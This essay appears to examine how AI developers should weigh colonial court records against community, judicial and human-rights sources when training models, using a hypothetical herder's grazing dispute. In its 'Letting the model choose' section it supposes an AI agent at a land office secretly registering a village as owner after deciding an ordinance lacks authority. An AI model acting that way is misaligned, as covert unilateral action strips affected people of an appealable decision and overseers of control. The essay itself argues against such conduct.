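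A model can also learn a rule from text that criticises it. Enkhbayar fine-tuned the same small model on prose that explained security flaws but contained no flawed code. The model then produced flawed code 33 per cent of the time, twice its original rate. A history that denounces the land court likewise has to explain what the court decided. Removing such histories would leave the model with fewer reasons to reject the court's rule, and might leave the uncritical textbook as the model's main source on it.

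Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, as in Talkie's practice conversations with Claude. If an older model had learned the land court's rule, a newer model trained on its text could learn the rule too, even if the developer had removed all the court's judgments from the newer model's training data.

To find out whether filtering has worked, a developer should test the model's advice as well as search its training data. If the advice to a herder is still that common grazing creates no property, the developer can look for the later texts that led to it. Some of these, such as a recent statute that herders helped to debate, may be worth keeping.

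### What deletion costs

Filters tend to remove more than their designers intend. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven common filters to samples of web text and counted the mentions of identifiable people that each one removed. A list of offensive words removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of mentions of Western men, compared with 3 per cent for women and 1.6 per cent for men from formerly colonised countries or minorities. A filter that favoured text resembling Wikipedia removed 17.2 per cent of mentions of men from those countries or minorities and 15.1 per cent of mentions of Western men, but fewer mentions of women. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) cites earlier findings that blocking pornography also removes text by or about gay and transgender people and text in African American English.

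Filtering out one subject also harms a model's performance on neighbouring subjects. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical text, their largest model's error rose by 0.44 on biology questions, compared with 0.03 on general questions. A land court's judgments are closely related to the villages' history, so a filter for colonial law could make a model less accurate about the people the filter was meant to protect.

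The loss is worst when a hostile archive holds the only written record of a people. Poedak and Bermoela, two enslaved people whom a Dutch East India Company bookkeeper freed in his will, may appear only in documents written by the Company and its servants. If a developer removed all such papers because the Company was an imposed institution, the training data might contain no record of either of them. Similarly, if the court's records are given a weight of zero, the 100 assembly records determine the whole answer, even though the only evidence of a group the assemblies excluded, such as the widows, would be any complaints the court recorded.

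A developer who filters a record out of the training data can still make it available in another way. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. This is a serious weakness when the information is about weapons, but it is useful for the land court's records. A developer could leave the eviction orders out of training and keep them in a database that the model searches when someone asks about the pasture. The herder would then see the judgment with its date and the magistrate's name, along with the list of families who had grazed their cattle there.

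## What should replace discounted records, and who should decide?

If a developer discounts the land court's judgments and puts nothing in their place, the model will still answer the herder's question from whatever else it has learned about common land, which may be English property textbooks or the case law of another colony. Discounting therefore helps only if the developer has something better to use, and the obvious source is the community whose customs the court misreported.

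### How South African judges look for living law

Judges in South Africa have to apply customary law, although they distrust much of what colonial officials wrote about it. Rautenbach (2017), in *Oral Law in Litigation in South Africa*, explains that judges can look up official customary law in statutes and judgments, but need somebody to give evidence of living customary law.

The Constitutional Court set out a method in *Shilubana v Nwamitwa* (2008). When a Tsonga chief died in 1968, his brother took over because the chief had a daughter, Phillia Shilubana, but no son. By 2001 the royal family, the tribal council and a large community meeting had agreed that Shilubana should be the next chief. Her uncle's son sued, arguing that custom did not allow it. Two lower courts agreed with him, but the Constitutional Court ruled for Shilubana.

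Judges using the court's method start with the community's past practice and treat old written records with caution. They then look at present practice, because a community has the right to change its own law. Finally, they weigh any change against legal certainty, existing rights and the constitution. The uncle's son would probably have won on past practice alone. In the pasture case, past practice would help show what the land court got wrong, but present practice matters more for advising the herder.

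In *Mayelane v Ngwenyama* (2013), a widow asked the courts to declare her late husband's second marriage invalid because she had not consented to it. The Constitutional Court requested more evidence of Tsonga custom and received statements from people in polygamous marriages, traditional leaders and scholars. Some said a first wife had to consent, and others said her husband only had to tell her. The majority saw these differences as "nuance and accommodation" rather than contradiction. They concluded that Tsonga law required the husband to inform his first wife, then developed the law to require her consent as well, because her rights to dignity and equality made it necessary.

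The judgment therefore contains both a finding about Tsonga custom and the judges' change to it. A model that learned from it only that "Tsonga law requires the first wife's consent" would attribute the judges' reform to the community. This would also be an inherited error, even though the court was legitimate and trying to be accurate.

Justice Raymond Zondo objected that nobody had cross-examined the witnesses, so the court had no way to resolve their disagreements. Rautenbach agrees, and supports a 1999 proposal by the South African Law Commission that parliament never took up. The proposal would let judges consult texts and experts, and appoint assessors from the community whose law is in question.

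The High Court in Johannesburg heard witnesses in person in *Mgenge v Mokoena* (2023). Siphiwe Mgenge's mother denied that her late son had married Maleshoane Mokoena. Mokoena had a marriage certificate, but the judge wanted to know what the families had done. An uncle described travelling to negotiate the bridewealth, which the families set at ten cattle. An expert testified that the custom of the bride's father's home applied, which was Sesotho, not Zulu or Ndebele. The families had slaughtered sheep and rubbed the fat on the groom's head. The judge accepted this as the handing over of the bride and held that the marriage was valid.

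The main weakness of such evidence is that witnesses often have something to gain, and a judge with their own values decides whom to believe. In a 1998 custody case, *Hlophe v Mahlalela*, the judge doubted the evidence of a Swazi chief's daughter because she did not distinguish culture from law. In *Mabena v Letsoalo*, from the same period, another judge accepted one woman's rather ambiguous account of a custom that let mothers negotiate bridewealth. Her account suited the new constitution's commitment to equality. A developer who interviews villagers would be similarly tempted to believe the witnesses whose accounts suit the developer's values, and no appeal court could correct the choice.

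Hearings are also too slow for a developer to hold one for each of a thousand grazing disputes, but a few dozen might be enough to check the land court's accuracy.

### Namibian communities that wrote down their own laws

Traditional communities in Namibia have made their laws easier to find by writing them down themselves. Hinz, who helped to organise this work, calls the method self-statement in *The ascertainment of customary law* (2012). Each community decides which parts of its law to write down and how to word them. It can amend the text without going to parliament, and its unwritten law stays in force. The first phase covered 17 of the 49 communities that the state then recognised, although some never delivered their texts. *Customary law ascertained* (2016), the third and last volume of these laws, stresses that the project does not aim to codify custom.

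Under the old custom in Owambo communities in northern Namibia, a dead man's land went to his mother's side of the family, who often evicted his widow. In 1993 leaders of six Owambo communities met, partly to bring their laws into line with Namibia's new constitution, and unanimously decided to stop these evictions. In *Stating the Customary*, Ubink (2011) studied the results in one Owambo community, Uukwambi, whose written laws now make the surviving spouse the owner of the house. Ubink found that people knew the new rule and mostly followed it, whereas statutes against evicting widows have had little success elsewhere in Africa.

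The leaders were changing custom as they recorded it, so their text is poor evidence of what people in Uukwambi used to do, though it may be better evidence of what they valued. In a survey there in 1992 and 1993, 95.7 per cent of respondents disagreed that a husband's family should inherit all his property. The new rule was closer to their opinion than the old custom was.

### Does writing custom down freeze it?

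Earlier attempts to record African custom suggest that replacement records could also misrepresent what people do. In colonial Kenya, panels of elders described rules that favoured elders over women and younger men, but applied more flexible rules when they sat as judges. Tanzania adopted a single code in the 1960s, but communities quietly kept following customs it left out. A Ghanaian judge told Ubink that "what is in the courts is the customary law", and felt bound by earlier cases even when he knew local practice differed.

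Hinz replies that Namibian leaders still treat the written rules as open to interpretation and meet regularly to amend them. Some communities leave exact fines out of the text so that they can adjust them for inflation. Hinz proposed a similar project for Southern Sudan, but researchers who had studied the courts there predicted that chiefs would treat any written version as a code, even if it was not intended as one.

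The evidence from Uukwambi partly supports the critics. Court sessions there usually begin with someone reading out the relevant written laws, and headmen have less freedom in setting fines than they used to. But flexibility is less attractive to people who have to rely on a headman's goodwill, and most of the villagers Ubink interviewed saw the change as an improvement because they could tell in advance what a fine would be.

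A language model would make customary law harder to change than a headman would. Uukwambi's leaders were already revising their laws during Ubink's fieldwork, and a model trained on the earlier text might keep quoting outdated fines for years. A developer should therefore store such laws in a database with their dates, so that the community can replace them. The database should also include the original-language text, because the Namibian project's translators struggled with legal concepts that have no exact English equivalent.

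### Who writes for the community?

Local elites are a more serious problem than freezing. Hinz admits that powerful, conservative or male members may try to manipulate the process, though he says communities increasingly resist them. In a comment published with Hinz's paper, the legal scholar Markus Böckenförde asks who represents the community. It could be the chief and elders, or something more like an assembly.

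Most people in Uukwambi seem to have had little to do with the written laws. Ubink asked 162 villagers whether their traditional authority had any, and 41 per cent said yes (57 per cent of the men and 29 per cent of the women). About two-thirds had never attended a traditional court meeting in their village. Nearly all those who knew about the laws approved of them, but this leaves out the majority who didn't know.

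The leaders still adopted a rule that helped widows. They were trying to recover popular support after years of working with the South African administration, and the president and a women's affairs official had urged them to protect widows. Without such pressure, the same method could produce a text that mainly served the leaders. If the herder's village wrote down its grazing law, a developer would need to know whether women and poorer herders had helped draft it.

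### Human rights as a baseline

A developer could avoid some of these difficulties by judging every rule, colonial or customary, against a common standard. One possibility Kolt and colleagues suggest for unjust laws is to align AI systems with the universal human rights in international law, even where a country's own law violates them. A land ordinance that excluded villagers because of their race would fail this test, as would a village custom that kept widows off the pasture.

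One objection to replacing discounted records with international human rights law is that most colonised peoples had no part in founding it. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions, when most of Africa was under colonial rule and had no vote. The European Convention on Human Rights, signed two years later, let governments decide whether to extend it to their colonies. The American Anthropological Association had warned in 1947 that a universal declaration might express only the values of western Europe and America. If a rule has no authority over people who had no part in making it, these documents may lack authority over colonised peoples too.

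Defenders reply that formerly colonised peoples later did much to shape this law. In *The Making of International Human Rights* (2016), the historian Steven Jensen credits countries such as Jamaica, Ghana, Liberia and the Philippines with leading its development in the 1960s, including that of the 1965 treaty against racial discrimination. The two main human rights covenants of 1966 begin with the right of peoples to self-determination, which the colonial powers had resisted. Indigenous representatives helped draft the UN's 2007 declaration on their rights. Only Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, and all four later endorsed it.

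This reply refutes the claim that human rights are simply a colonial imposition. It is less convincing about authority, because governments did most of the negotiating, and a new government may have inherited both the land ordinance and an interest in keeping it. But the case for human rights does not rest only on who wrote them, since protection from eviction without a hearing is valuable to the villagers whether or not their representatives attended the conference.

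A case from Kenya shows how this baseline could help herders. In the 1970s the government removed the Endorois, a herding people, from their land around Lake Bogoria to make a game reserve. In a decision published in 2010, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights held that their traditional possession of the land was equivalent to a full title from the state. A model that applied this principle could not give every herder the answer that common grazing creates no property. Human rights can rule out some norms and protect a community's right to have its own, but someone still has to find out what those norms are, such as which families may use which wells in a dry year.

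### Public input into AI principles

A company can ask the public which principles its models should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues, describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this with about 1,000 American adults. Participants cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements about how an AI system should behave, and could add statements of their own. The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a model on it. This model showed less social bias than one trained on a constitution Anthropic had written, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

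The experiment shows that public input can change a trained model without making it less capable. OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025 with about 1,000 people from several countries and used the results to revise its guidelines for models. OpenAI made the final decisions, adopting some of the participants' suggested changes and declining or postponing others.

Such exercises are not designed for a small population with an unusual grievance. The Endorois number about 60,000 in a country of roughly 50 million, so a random sample of 1,000 Kenyans would include about one of them. The American project also selected statements with support across different groups of participants, which is a sensible way to find common ground but would discard a claim that only the Endorois supported. A developer could survey the Endorois separately, but would then have to decide how much their answers should count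 relative to everyone else's.

### Indigenous control of data

Indigenous data governance starts from the claim that a people should have authority over data about them. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of researchers and advocates, published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). They complement earlier principles for open science, which encourage researchers to make data easy to find and reuse but don't address who might be harmed by the reuse. The CARE principles also cover data that governments have collected, so if the villagers are an Indigenous people, their descendants would have a say in how a developer used the land court's files.

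Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has put similar ideas into practice. In 2018 about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of Māori speech for it in ten days. Te Hiku Media used the recordings to build software that transcribes the language, and later reported 92 per cent accuracy. It refused to sell the recordings to outside companies and wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, under which it decides who may use the data and expects Māori to benefit.

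The project produced a working tool under Māori control, but the licence covers only the data that Te Hiku Media holds. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech model trained on audio from the internet, including about 1,400 hours labelled as Māori. Te Hiku Media objected that OpenAI had not obtained Māori consent. Community control is therefore effective for new recordings but much weaker for anything already online, which could include the land court's judgments. Community control also raises again the question of who represents the community, since an organisation that controls a people's records could restrict the ones that embarrass its own leaders.

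### Who should set the weights?

All these sources could contribute, but someone has to decide how much weight each one gets. Kolt and colleagues similarly ask whose law an AI system should follow, and whether legislators, courts, developers or users have the authority to decide that.

At present developers mostly decide, because they have the data. Held, Harris and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* that the people who select a dataset often also recruit its annotators and write their instructions. This makes them the main authority on its labels. They also found that institutions in western Europe and Britain's former settler colonies published over 60 per cent of research papers on language technology in every period they examined. A developer in one of these countries may know little about the pasture and has no mandate from anyone who uses it.

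The state can claim a mandate if it is democratic, and it has the right to say what its current law is. But it is a party to many of these disputes. If the land office's title to other pastures also comes from the old court, the government will want that court's records to count heavily. Courts are more independent, and they have to hear both sides and give reasons. They only decide the cases people bring, though, and a judge who can settle who owns one pasture is poorly placed to choose weights for millions of documents.

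The affected population knows most about its own values and has the most to lose if a model gets them wrong. But it may be divided, and its members have a stake in the land. More importantly, part of the question isn't theirs to decide, because how often the magistrate recorded custom accurately is a matter of fact.

It would therefore be better to separate the factual question from the others. A panel of historians, with assessors whom the villagers choose, could estimate the court's accuracy from a sample of disputes and hear objections from the settler's heirs. The villagers should decide how a model describes their present customs, as long as women and poorer herders take part and the result respects everyone's basic rights. The developer would apply the weights and publish both the weights and the reasons for them. This would fit a proposal by Kolt and colleagues to give outsiders access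 to the legal data and design decisions behind AI systems. Such a panel would be expensive, so it makes most sense where a model will influence decisions about land, family or liberty.

### Letting the model choose

A developer could skip the panel and train a capable model to decide for itself which laws deserve obedience. Kolt and colleagues warn that this could make the law less certain, undermine its equal application and in time erode the rule of law. They note that prosecutors and judges already have some such discretion. But those officials usually answer to a superior, an appeal court or voters, and each handles a limited number of cases, whereas a single model could apply the same mistaken judgment in every land office in the country.

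Discounting the records is consistent with the warning, since a model can give the court's judgments little weight and still report accurately that the ordinance is in force. The danger arises if the land office's AI agent decides that the ordinance has no authority and secretly registers the village as owner. A neighbour with a competing claim would then lose the land without any official having made a decision he could appeal.

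Total obedience is also dangerous. Kolt and colleagues point out that breaking the law is sometimes right, as in some acts of civil disobedience, and that AI systems that never resist the law would create problems of their own. When a rule seems gravely unjust, it is safer for the agent to refuse openly and pass the decision to a person whom the herder and her neighbour can both hold to account.

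### When a state denies the rejection

The hardest cases arise when a government insists that the population accepts its institutions. In 1969 Indonesia had to let the people of western New Guinea choose whether to remain part of Indonesia. Officials selected just over a thousand Papuans to decide for about 800,000 people, and those selected agreed unanimously to stay. Many historians have concluded that they did so under intimidation. Indonesia still treats the result as valid, and a developer who relied on its official records would find no sign of dissent in the vote.

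When a government denies that people reject its authority, a developer can ask whether it would have said so regardless of the facts, just as with the land court's finding that nobody owned the pasture. The developer can ask the same about an exile movement's claim that everyone rejects the government. If both would have made their claims regardless, the developer has to look for other evidence, such as petitions, boycotts or votes in which opponents could campaign safely.

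An outside body can sometimes examine the claims. Kenya told the African Commission that the Endorois were not a distinct people entitled to special protection. The commission considered their history, culture and ties to the land, and disagreed. But it could not make Kenya comply, and a decade after the decision the Endorois had still not recovered their land.

A developer has even less power than the commission, and may want the government as a customer. If the government makes the land office use the old court's rule, the developer can't change the law by adjusting a dataset. But it can refuse to let the model tell the herder that her great-grandparents agreed to the rule, and it can decline the contract if the government demands that the model say so.
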